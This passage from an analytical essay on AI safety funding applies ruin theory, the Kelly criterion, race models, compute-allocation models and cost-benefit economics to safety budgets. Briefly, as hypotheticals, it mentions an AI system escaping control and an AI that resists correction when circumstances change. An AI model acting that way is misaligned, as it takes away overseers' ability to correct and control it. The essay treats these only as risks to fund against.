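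Carpenter and colleagues want the two groups to stay independent, presumably so that the writers don't grade their own stories. They also expect the exercise to calm some fears, because an underwriter who has to trace each step of a disaster may find that several steps are unlikely. But it could also heighten fears, because people often find detailed stories more convincing, even though every added detail makes a story less probable. Underwriters should also give little probability to an attack on one exact date and subway line. They need to consider the whole set of similar attacks, and someone has to judge how large that set is.

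The steps also depend on one another. If a disaster needs three failures that each have a 10% chance, its probability is 0.1% when they are independent and 10% when they always occur together. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect this dependence, and that most measure only what a model can do. A risk estimate also needs to cover who would use the capability, against what target and with what result.

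Scenario writing will probably help most with the middle rows of the earlier table of AI risks, such as attacks on infrastructure and engineered pandemics. Underwriters know something about power cuts and disease, and the losses are finite, as the Lévy model requires. Extinction could enter the model only if someone assigned it a finite size of loss, and underwriters have no special skill in doing that. Scenario writing also cannot measure the risks that nobody has imagined. A funder could at least check whether each new round of scenarios still adds large losses, in which case there are probably more to find.

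### Limits on ruin and worst cases

Some methods promise to protect a decision-maker without needing an exact probability. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, keep growth as the goal but add a limit on how likely capital is ever to fall to a chosen level. To keep the chance of falling to a share α of starting capital at or below β, it is enough to choose a stake for which

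E[R^(−λ)] ≤ 1, where λ = ln β / ln α

and R is the factor by which one bet multiplies capital. The reasoning is the same as for Lundberg's ceiling on ruin. For the bet with a 55% chance of winning, suppose the bettor wants at most a 10% chance of ever losing half. The largest permitted stake is about 4.6% of capital instead of 10%, and growth falls from 0.50% to 0.36% a round.

The limit is only as reliable as the estimated odds used to set it. If the bet really wins 52% of the time, the chance of losing half at that stake is about 60%, not 10%. A cap on the risk of ruin has the same weakness when used to set a safety budget. Suppose a funder has 100 units to spend, the risk of catastrophe is 4%, every 25 units of spending halve it, and the funder wants it no higher than 1%. The catastrophe programme then gets 50 units and present harms get the rest. If the starting risk is really 8%, those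 50 units reduce it only to 2%, and meeting the cap would take 75. If it is above 16%, even the whole budget is too small. The cap is useful for setting how much safety to aim for, but the funder still has to estimate the risk.

Worst-case methods replace the single estimate with a range and plan for the worst value in it. A bettor who knows only that the chance of winning an even-money bet is between 52% and 58% plans for 52% and stakes 4% of the bankroll. If the range extends down to 50%, the stake is zero. Similarly, a funder who puts the chance of catastrophe between 1% and 25% sets the safety budget as if it were 25%. A less cautious version chooses the division with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse the funder does than if they had known the true probability.

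| How the funder deals with the range | Units for the catastrophe programme | Regret if the risk is 1% | Regret if the risk is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for the lowest figure | 17 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Makes the largest regret as small as possible | 64 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Averages the two figures | 72 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Plans for the worst case | 83 | 0.46 | 0 |

Regret is in percentage points of society's value. The last three rows have similar regret and the first is clearly the worst, so a funder who accepts the probability range and the programme's effectiveness can give the programme roughly two thirds to four fifths of the budget without settling the dispute over probability.

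The result depends heavily on both conditions. If the funder also accepts that control research might do nothing, the worst case becomes a high risk that money can't reduce, and a strict worst-case planner would give the catastrophe programme nothing. The method can therefore justify giving the programme nearly all of the budget or none of it, depending on which uncertainty the funder includes. The funder needs to justify the ends of the range as carefully as it would a single estimate.

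Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine estimates of overall risk with firm guarantees against specified unacceptable events. Such a guarantee doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how likely the event is. AI developers can't yet offer much of this, because they don't fully understand the inner workings of the systems they train. The paper therefore calls for research into AI designs whose safety people can verify. A funder who distrusts all the probabilities has a particular reason to support that work, though nobody knows whether it can succeed for the most capable systems.

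Perrier (2025) suggests another shortcut in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*. In the paper's toy model, an AI system is harmless until some quantity, such as computing power or autonomy, passes a critical level, and then it suddenly becomes dangerous. Since no large loss can happen without a crossing, the chance of a large loss can't exceed the chance of a crossing. A regulator could therefore limit the risk of a large loss by controlling the chance of a crossing, without estimating how bad a catastrophe might be. But the bound follows from assuming that nothing terrible happens below the threshold, and nobody has yet shown which quantity to measure or where its threshold lies.

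### Learning without going broke

A decision-maker who doesn't know the odds can learn about them by trying things. Statisticians study this with the multi-armed bandit problem. A player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts and has to balance trying them all against playing the one that seems best. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) adds a budget that changes by at most one unit each round, and play stops for good if the budget reaches zero. One of the paper's examples is a drug trial that doctors must halt if patients do too badly.

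Which machine is best depends on the player's budget. Suppose machine A wins a unit 10% of the time, loses one 1% of the time and otherwise does nothing, while machine B wins 60% of the time and loses 30%. B earns more on average, 0.30 units a round against 0.09. But a player who starts with three units and plays only B has a 12.5% chance of eventually going broke, compared with 0.1% for playing only A. The long-run reward is roughly the chance of surviving multiplied by what a survivor would earn, so the player should start with A and move to B after building up a reserve.

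That advice assumes the player knows which machine is which. Riou and colleagues prove that when the player doesn't, no policy has the lowest chance of ruin in every environment, and none earns the most in every environment. For example, a player might have one unit and two machines, one that wins 90% of the time and one that loses 90% of the time. Whichever machine a policy tries first will be the losing one in some environment, where it will usually ruin the player before they can use what they learned, and a policy that began with the other machine would have done far better.

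Riou and colleagues therefore look for policies that can't be improved in one environment without doing worse in another. Their policy starts by playing whatever has worked so far, explores only once the reserve is larger, and then settles on the best machine. In the ordinary problem, the early rounds are the time to experiment, but with a small budget, that is when experiments are most dangerous.

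For a society with few reserves, this is an argument for introducing AI first where it has a good record and delaying riskier uses until institutions are stronger. It applies to harms such as fraud or local system failures, where each mistake does little damage and people can learn from it. It doesn't apply to a loss of control that ended everything, because the model limits each loss to one unit and this would be like a machine that can take the whole budget in one round. Evidence about that risk has to be gathered without taking it, such as by testing systems too weak or too well isolated to do lasting damage.

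## Deciding when to spend and how much to hold back

Evidence about a terminal risk is useful only if it arrives before the catastrophe, so a funder has to divide a budget over time as well as between programmes. Good reasons for a government or company to delay using a risky AI system are often reasons for a funder to spend money on safety sooner.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society can deploy a new AI system this year, next year or never, and that only these two years count. The system has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it brings a benefit of 10 units a year. Otherwise it does harm as soon as society uses it.

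If society can switch a dangerous system off after losing 20 units, deploying now offers a 90% chance of gaining 20 units and a 10% chance of losing 20, which is worth 16 units on average. Waiting a year for tests that reveal whether the system is dangerous is worth only 9 units, because society gives up a year of benefits. In this case, society should learn by using the system.

Now suppose nobody can undo the harm, so a dangerous system does 100 units of damage. Waiting is worth 9 units on average, because the tests would stop a dangerous system, while deploying now is worth 18 − 10 = 8. Deploying now would still pass a simple cost-benefit analysis that left out the option to wait. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until they know more its option value. Here that value comes from the tests, not the delay itself. If they missed more than one dangerous system in ten, deploying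 now would be better. Someone has to pay for good tests early enough for the results to affect the decision.

Society could also adopt the technology gradually. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that it does so in a 2024 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in which society learns about a technology's risks over time. The example shows why irreversible damage favours going slowly. Suppose society uses the system in a tenth of the economy this year, with a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of any harm, and finds out whether it is safe. This plan is worth 9.7 units if society can switch the system off, much less than the 16 from full deployment. If the harm is permanent, the plan is worth 8.9, more than the 8 from full deployment.

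Gradual adoption loses this advantage when damage doesn't depend on how widely people use the system. If a single copy could escape control and cause the full loss of 100, a trial in a tenth of the economy would carry the whole risk for a tenth of the benefit, and the plan would have a slightly negative value. A 2025 model by Joshua Gans, which Gan also cites, generally favours faster adoption because society learns from adoption. As in the survival bandit problem, this reasoning applies only to harms that society survives.

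### When a rival may deploy first

Waiting is also less attractive if someone else might deploy the system in the meantime. In the example with permanent harm, suppose a rival might release the system untested and keep all the benefit. If the chance of this is just over 5%, waiting is no better than deploying now.

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, builds a model of such a race between two countries trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every human cognitive task. Standard investment theory predicts that great uncertainty makes investors delay irreversible projects, sometimes even in a winner-takes-all race. Tan argues that the theory fails here because it assumes that a failed project costs only the money invested in it. A catastrophe from AGI would also hit the country that waited. The payoffs are

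leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

where V is the value of safe AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, S is the follower's share of the value, D is the cost of catastrophe to each country and I is the leader's investment. The term (1 − π)D is the same in both lines. It cancels out when a country compares leading with following, so a worse catastrophe doesn't make leading any less attractive.

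Suppose the winner takes the whole value V, the chance of safety is 80%, the investment is 1 and each country loses 20 in a catastrophe. Leading is better than following once V exceeds 1.25, but it is profitable on average only once V exceeds 6.25. If V is 3, the leader expects to lose 2.6 and the follower 4, so each country prefers to lead despite the expected loss. If each country lost 40 in a catastrophe instead, the break-even value would rise to 11.25, but the race would still start at 1.25.

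A country that considers itself more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to rush. If it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance, leading avoids an expected loss of 1. That covers the whole investment, so the country would race however small the prize. Tan infers that a limited disaster might speed up the race, because it would raise everyone's estimate of D without changing who wins.

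The proposed remedies change the payoffs. Sharing the prize works in the example if the follower is guaranteed at least four ninths of it. Making the leader liable for a catastrophe also works in principle, but Tan's formula for the necessary liability doesn't follow from the paper's own equations. The formula gives zero in a winner-takes-all race, whereas by the equations the leader would have to bear an additional cost as large as D. No company or country could post enough collateral to cover that cost if the catastrophe were extinction.

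The model gives weaker support to the claim that racing is inevitable. The follower shares in the catastrophe because the model assumes that the rival deploys at once with an equally unsafe system. If both countries held back in the example, each would get zero, which is better than losing 2.6. The thresholds also treat the chance of safety as fixed, although Tan assumes elsewhere that it rises with research time, so they leave out what the countries could gain by waiting together. Reliable monitoring could help them wait while neither is close to AGI. Tan warns that near the end, a country that learned from monitoring that its rival was about to finish might instead rush to release an unsafe system first. A funder who wants monitoring to help therefore needs to fund it early.

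### Putting safety research first

If competition limits how long anyone can wait, a developer has to decide how much safety research to do in the time available. Gan models this decision with a laboratory whose computing power is split among capability research, safety research and serving customers. A regulator chooses the split to minimize the chance of catastrophe.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over this period, and the hazard rate at any moment is

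[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−K)

Here h is the danger of having a system at that level for another month, k is the danger of each step to a stronger system, and K is the stock of safety knowledge, which Gan writes as S. Adding ln 2, about 0.69, to that stock halves every later hazard. Slower progress means more months of exposure at each level but also more time to build knowledge.

At "full speed", the laboratory gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and the period lasts 18 months. The regulator can make customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received in that time, or about two months' worth. The table shows some ways to use this allowance while leaving capability research at 50%.

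| Plan | Share of compute for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant increase | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, down to 5% halfway through | 51.0% |

Customers lose the same amount under the last three plans, and none of these plans delays anything, so better timing alone lowers the risk by up to 6.7 percentage points. Early safety work is valuable because it protects against all the danger still to come. Customers also lose less when the laboratory takes away a given share of compute early, because it has less compute and weaker models then.

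If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the twelve-stage plan lowers it to about 14%. This is really the same result, since in both cases the plan cuts the total hazard over the period by just under half. It is therefore weak evidence about how much danger there is, and Gan describes the numbers as a conditional scenario. They rest on these assumptions:

- The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats it as the top of a range that starts at 25%.
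- Safety research works well. Gan sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the 75% risk to 40%. Half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share.
- Safety knowledge never becomes outdated, and the danger ends when the takeoff period does.
- Compute doubles every six months. Research speed and the quality of service per unit of compute both rise tenfold by the end.
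- There is one laboratory, and it obeys the regulator. Rivals appear only through a rule that no advance may come more than 12 months late.

The case for spending early is probably more robust than the percentages, but it also depends on the model's assumptions. Safety learning in the model depends on the share of compute spent on it, so 5% of a small stock produces as much learning as 5% of a large one. If learning instead grew with the square root of the laboratory's total compute, early work would lose the advantage it gets from compute growth, though it would still have more danger left to protect against. Some economic growth models move resources towards safety over time, because a richer society gains less from extra consumption. Later research could also be better if it needed access to stronger systems. In Gan's model, though, safety research would have to become more than three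 times as productive over the period to reverse the advice to spend early.

A developer must also decide whether to take all the compute for safety from customers or some of it from capability research. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate but delays all the benefits of the finished system. In the main scenario, taking the compute from customers sacrifices less, and also allowing cuts to capability research would lower the 51% risk by less than a percentage point. This changes if capability research uses more than about 64% of compute. Gan reports that Anthropic's listing documents imply that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That suggests slowing capability research, though the 73% also includes free users and internal use.

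The regulator in this model controls a laboratory's compute, which a philanthropic funder doesn't. The funder's closest equivalent is to pay for knowledge that many later systems can use, before those systems arrive. Apart from catastrophe, the only harm in the model is lost services, so it leaves out fraud and discrimination. A funder can therefore use it to decide when to spend the catastrophe programme's share, but not to divide the 100 units between the two programmes.

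### The funder's own capital

The Kelly criterion applies almost literally to a funder's endowment, because the endowment compounds and its managers choose how much to stake on each investment. For many safety funders, the main investment is in AI companies. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Berger's $40 billion projection also depends on such wealth. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies under scrutiny. For example, Redwood Research, the laboratory that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

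In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Chen wrote the questions for a strategy summit in October 2026 and collected comments from about five people. One commenter passed on a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's model, but would have guessed higher.

Suppose AI shares either lose 80% over two years or gain 50%, and the alternative is cash. For a bet that gains a share b of the stake with probability p and loses a share a with probability q, the Kelly stake is

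f* = p/a − q/b

With a 10% chance of a crash, the funder should hold 0.9/0.8 − 0.1/0.5, or 92.5% of its capital, in AI shares. The holding falls to 60% if the chance is 20%, and to 27.5% if it is 30%. Even at 30%, the shares gain 11% on average, so an investor who cared only about the average return would put all their capital in them. The usual reasons for fractional Kelly apply here too, so a prudent holding would be smaller.

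A safety funder also has to consider how much good its money would do after a crash. One of Chen's commenters suggests that losing the funding might not matter much, because it would do much less good in a world where AI progress was probably slower and rapidly self-improving systems were less imminent. But Chen suspects that several major funders are heavily exposed to AI, as are employees of AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation. If three quarters of the field's money were in AI shares, an 80% fall in those shares would erase 60% of it, and any funder who still had cash could rescue good projects that had lost their support.

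If the benefits of grants grow with the logarithm of spending, the funder can account for this consideration by adjusting the odds of a crash before applying the Kelly formula. The funder should halve the odds if doubling its remaining money would do half as much good after a crash as without one, and double them if it would do twice as much.

| Chance of a crash | AI shares if money is half as useful after a crash | If it is equally useful | If it is twice as useful |
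|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 92.5% | 66% |
| 20% | 89% | 60% | 17% |
| 30% | 68% | 27.5% | 0% |

At a 20% chance of a crash, the best holding of AI shares ranges from 17% to 89%, depending on a question that can't be answered with financial data. The two programmes may also need different reserves. A crash might slow the arrival of dangerous new systems, but it wouldn't stop criminals from using existing ones for fraud. The case for holding AI shares is therefore weaker for money meant for present-day harms than for money meant for catastrophic risk.

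The formula doesn't account for conflicts of interest. In a November 2026 addition to *Ariels Shortform* (2024), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous Ariel_ argues that people who work on AI safety should keep at most 10% to 20% of their wealth in AI, because a coordinated pause in development could disrupt markets, and people deciding whether to support one shouldn't have much of their wealth depending on AI. The argument is at least as strong for a foundation, which might have to fund campaigns or research that would reduce the value of its endowment.

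A funder also needs a reserve to cover its promises to grantees. If it has 100 units and has promised 20 a year for three years, it needs 60 left after a crash, so it can't put more than half its capital in AI shares, which is less than the Kelly figure of 60% at a 20% risk. Grantees that have hired staff because of those promises may be unable to restart after a funding gap, so the funder's problem is close to an insurer's.

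*Most donors get risk wrong*, an essay by a donation adviser, observes that many donors hold their money at close to maximum risk, often in one company's shares, but give it only to the organisations with the most evidence behind them. The mathematics supports nearly the opposite, because a large investment loss reduces all later giving, while a failed grant costs only its own amount. A donor with safer investments could afford to back more unproven projects, provided those projects can't do great harm.

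### Giving now or later

Even a funder with perfectly safe investments has to decide how much to give this year. Early grants can train people and start organisations that take years to become useful. A funder who waits can use better evidence, but may be too late to influence the important decisions. If the new money from AI fortunes comes, that funder would also have to compete with it for good projects.

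For a small donor who can't noticeably change total spending, waiting is worthwhile only if savings grow faster than the usefulness of a grant falls. If a dollar next year does two thirds as much good as a dollar now, savings have to grow by 50% in a year to make up the difference. A large funder faces diminishing returns in both years and should usually spread its spending. If each doubling of next year's spending does two thirds as much good as a doubling this year, the best split is to spend 60% now and save 40%. When benefits are logarithmic, as here, the expected return on savings doesn't affect the split, because a higher return funds more grants later but makes each extra one proportionally less valuable.

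AI shares may not earn high returns at a time when grants are useful. The shares would do best if AI advanced quickly. The danger would then be greatest, but little time would remain and other donors would be rich too. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) presents the case for keeping some money until then. MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss paying for AI labour during an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. If AI systems could do safety research by then, a funder could spend late without waiting for people to acquire the skills. But the funder would have to trust the systems' work when errors could do the most harm.

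People sometimes cite past losses to argue for saving. A comment quoted in *The funding conversation we left unfinished* suggests that if donors had listened to the economist Philip Trammell, who favoured saving for more important times, they might have put aside much of the FTX money before the exchange collapsed. This supports a reserve only if the money is kept somewhere safe, because savings left in FTX's own token would have been lost with the company.

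A shortage of staff can also force a funder to hold money back. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff explain that they closed an open call for proposals because they couldn't both run it and seek out people to fill gaps in the field. A funder in that position can't make next year's grants early without choosing them less carefully. Hiring and training grantmakers is then one of the better uses of early money, because it lets the funder spend more money well later.

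## Checking the answer against cost-benefit models

Economists can estimate how much a society should spend on preventing an AI catastrophe without ruin theory or the Kelly criterion. They compare what people would pay to avoid a risk of death with the cost of lowering that risk, as governments already do for road safety and pollution. Their answers for AI depend especially on judgments about how well the spending works and how much worse extinction is than poverty.

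### What a small risk of death is worth

American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. They base this figure on what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Jones, whose 2025 paper supports spending at least 1% of GDP on AI risk, applies this value to extinction. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual American GDP per person of about $85,000.

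This calculation counts only people who are already alive. There are about 340 million Americans, so lowering their chance of extinction by one in a million is worth about $3.4 billion. A grant programme costing $1 billion would pay for itself if it lowered that chance by about 1 in 3.4 million. A funder can use this figure as the threshold a programme has to meet, but not to predict whether it will, because nobody can measure so small a change.

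Jones also points to the COVID-19 pandemic. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when the disease threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of them, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. The pandemic response shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid death, though Jones acknowledges it doesn't show that 4% was the right amount. People also made that sacrifice over a short period, when they could easily see the danger.

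### Jones's model of safety spending

In the model, society has an income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. The risk arrives once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years, and δ(x) is the chance that it kills everyone. Society chooses x to maximize

u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × βV

where u is the utility of consumption, V is the value of future life and β discounts it to the present. At the best level of spending,

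u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the utility lost by giving up one more unit of consumption. The right side is the reduction in risk which that unit buys, multiplied by the value of the future. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c)c)

The first factor, η, is the effectiveness of spending, or the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the size of the risk, and the third is the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American consumption is about $56,000 per person a year, so a life valued at $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, which would justify spending a little under 2% of GDP.

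Effectiveness changes as spending rises, so Jones also specifies the whole risk function:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes it. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, half of it is removable, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For the United States, this budget is about $4.7 trillion a year.

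If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best budget falls to 8.3%, and if only a fifth of the risk is removable, it falls to 5.9%. Much more effective spending also lowers the budget, to 12.5%, because less money is needed. The baseline gives future generations no weight, and adding one the size of today's population raises the budget to 29.5%.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. On average, the best budget was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, zero in 33%, and between zero and 1% in about 2%. Jones chose the input ranges to cover a wide set of possibilities, so the shares of runs aren't probabilities that safety spending is justified.

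The best budget is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. This happens if the risk is small, if little of it can be removed, or if the spending works poorly. The earlier budget examples could never give zero because they assumed that each doubling of spending removes the same share of a loss, which makes the first few dollars extremely productive. In Jones's function, the first dollar has only a limited effect, so the best budget for a weak programme can be zero.

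### Counting all ten years of the cost

The March 2025 draft of the paper appears to contain a mistake that changes these results. In the baseline case, only half of the 1% risk can be removed, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that, or a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is $85,000 per person. The spending should therefore fail a cost-benefit test.

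It passes in the draft because the equations include ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when calculating what society gives up. If the cost covers all ten years, the first dollar in the baseline case returns only about 42 cents, and the best budget is zero. The table compares the two methods using Jones's equations, but only the first two figures in the middle column appear in the paper.

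| Case, over ten years | Best budget by Jones's method | Best budget counting ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk (baseline) | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% risk, counting one future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 1% risk, spending ten times as effective | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| 5% risk | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | 39.5% | 15.8% |

With the full cost, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk over the decade passes about 2.4%, and the best budget reaches 1% of GDP at about 2.6%. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% should still favour a very large budget. But the survey mean of 14.4% over a century is about 1.5% per decade at a constant hazard rate, which is too low to justify spending at the baseline effectiveness unless future generations also count.

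The same correction matters for the simulations. Across the ranges Jones used, the first dollar returns about 52 cents on average, so a government that had to choose one budget without knowing which run was closest to the truth would spend nothing. If the range of risks extends to 10% instead of 2%, the average return rises to about $2.60 and some spending is clearly worthwhile.

None of this is good evidence that current safety budgets are too large. The baseline assumes that $1 billion of American spending lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 9 million, but nobody has measured this effect. The first few billion dollars in a young field could easily reduce the risk three times as much per dollar, enough to justify the spending. The case for spending 1% of GDP is weaker than the draft suggests, because it assumes that hundreds of billions of dollars a year would be equally effective.

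### Accepting extinction risk in exchange for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones studied how much risk a society should accept for the benefits of AI. The results are relevant to the Kelly criterion because the Kelly objective is logarithmic utility. In the case described earlier, with 10% growth and a 1% yearly chance of extinction, the acceptable total risk was one in three under logarithmic utility, 4% at a risk aversion of 2, and 2% at a risk aversion of 3. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not use AI at all at any of these three levels of risk aversion.

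In a second model, society faces the risk of extinction only once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption unlimited at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
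| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The middle row can be reproduced from Jones's formula, which gives the future without AI a value of 325 at a risk aversion of 2. Growth of 10% raises this to about 342, so society should accept a risk of at most 1 − 325/342, or about 4.9%. Even unlimited consumption would raise the value only to 350, because utility has a ceiling and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Halving mortality as well as raising growth gives 458, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

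So a cautious society might accept a large extinction risk for better medicine but not for more wealth. But this compares adopting AI with never adopting it. If narrower AI systems, or the same systems after more safety research, could produce the same medical advances, society would have no reason to accept a 29% risk. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further.

Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so enough extra consumption can justify any risk short of certain extinction. The Kelly criterion rules out such a bet, but Jones's calculation allows it because the floor described earlier makes extinction equivalent to everyone living on about $100 a year.

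Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much more cautious conclusions than Jones. They suppose that transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, takes over major decisions. Growth would rise from 1.75% to 30% a year if the AI's goals matched human welfare, but everyone would die at once if they didn't. With a discount rate of 3%, society should accept a 45% risk of extinction under logarithmic utility, but only 0.28% at their preferred risk aversion of 1.5.

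Much of this caution comes from how they value life. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, that level is one dollar a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's figure of six. The last column below keeps their growth and discount rates but uses Jones's value of life.

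| Risk aversion | Acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner's model | Acceptable risk with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Greater risk aversion still lowers the acceptable risk in both columns, but Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that AI should be almost completely safe depends on valuing life far more highly than governments do. Perhaps people should value humanity's survival that highly, since governments base their figures on individual deaths. But that claim needs a moral argument, and Growiec and Prettner instead assume it when they choose their scale.

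The analysis also covers dangers that arrive late. For example, an AI system could start with suitable goals but resist correction when circumstances change. At a risk aversion of 1.5, society would accept AI that was certain to cause extinction eventually, but only if this took at least 196 years. If the risk instead kept rising with consumption, society would refuse AI altogether at the same risk aversion.

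Finally, Growiec and Prettner calculate that, under logarithmic utility, society would give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that current spending on AI safety is far too low. But their figure is only the most that a complete solution could be worth. Like Jones's $100,000 per person, it doesn't account for whether the available research would work.

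### Growth as a way out of danger

So far, faster growth has meant more risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that it can also reduce the total risk, because society passes through dangerous stages of technology more quickly. If a stage carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, a society that takes 40 years to get through it faces a total chance of 18%, while one that takes 20 years faces 9.5%. Stopping partway would be worst, because the yearly risk would continue until a catastrophe happened.

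This helps only if a safer stage follows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect one. In their model the hazard rate is

δ = constant × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that society doesn't give up for safety. A poor society consumes everything, and the hazard rises as technology advances. A richer one gains less from extra consumption and has a more valuable future to protect, so it gives up more for safety and the hazard eventually falls. In one of their simulations, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks in around 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

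A society can survive indefinitely only if its risk aversion is above 1. This excludes the Kelly objective, which is logarithmic utility and has a risk aversion of exactly 1. Under logarithmic utility, the yearly risk of catastrophe falls only in proportion to one divided by the number of years. These risks add up without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. A more cautious society shifts resources to safety fast enough to keep the total finite. The exact threshold depends on the form of the model's equations, but the result is a good reason not to treat Kelly growth as a guarantee of survival.

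The argument applies to AI only with major qualifications. In the main model, danger comes from having a technology, whereas Häggström worries about the danger of repeatedly introducing new ones. If each new system carries a fixed risk, releasing 35 of them in five years is as dangerous as releasing them in ten, but the faster schedule is worse if it leaves less time for testing. Gan's model of a laboratory includes both kinds of danger, and slower progress in that model also gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate.

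Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that technology advances across the board and that governments respond well to the risk. They show that if only the dangerous technology speeds up while safety improves on its own schedule, catastrophe can become certain where survival had been possible. Speeding up AI capabilities alone is closer to that case. Their results therefore support general economic growth more than a faster AI race, and they state that they aren't arguing against regulating risky technologies.

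### Why catastrophes can't always be judged separately

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that it can be a mistake for a government to run separate cost-benefit tests on large programmes for AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and fund every one that passes.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen in the future unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and in the future. Society has a risk aversion of 2 and would pay up to 40% to prevent one if the other were still going to happen. Each programme therefore passes its own test. But the total welfare scores, where less negative is better, are:

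| Choice | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Prevent neither | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | −4.73 |

Society should prevent only one of the two catastrophes, even though they are identical. Paying for the first programme makes society poorer, so giving up another 35% hurts more. The second programme also achieves less, because preventing the first catastrophe has already made the future richer. If society had already paid its maximum of 40% for the first programme, it would give up at most a third of what was left for the second, which is less than the 35% it costs.

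Martin and Pindyck summarise their general result as "benefits add, costs multiply". They measure benefits and costs in utility, and write B for a programme's benefit and K for its cost. If society is already going to prevent catastrophe 1, it should prevent catastrophe 2 only if

B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁

An ordinary test would require only that the ratio exceed 1. Preventing catastrophes in order of severity can also fail, because it is sometimes best to prevent two smaller ones and leave the largest. Small programmes interact too if there are enough of them. If society would pay 2% of consumption to prevent each of many similar catastrophes, and preventing each one costs 1.5%, it should prevent only 17 of them at a risk aversion of 2 and only 9 at a risk aversion of 3.

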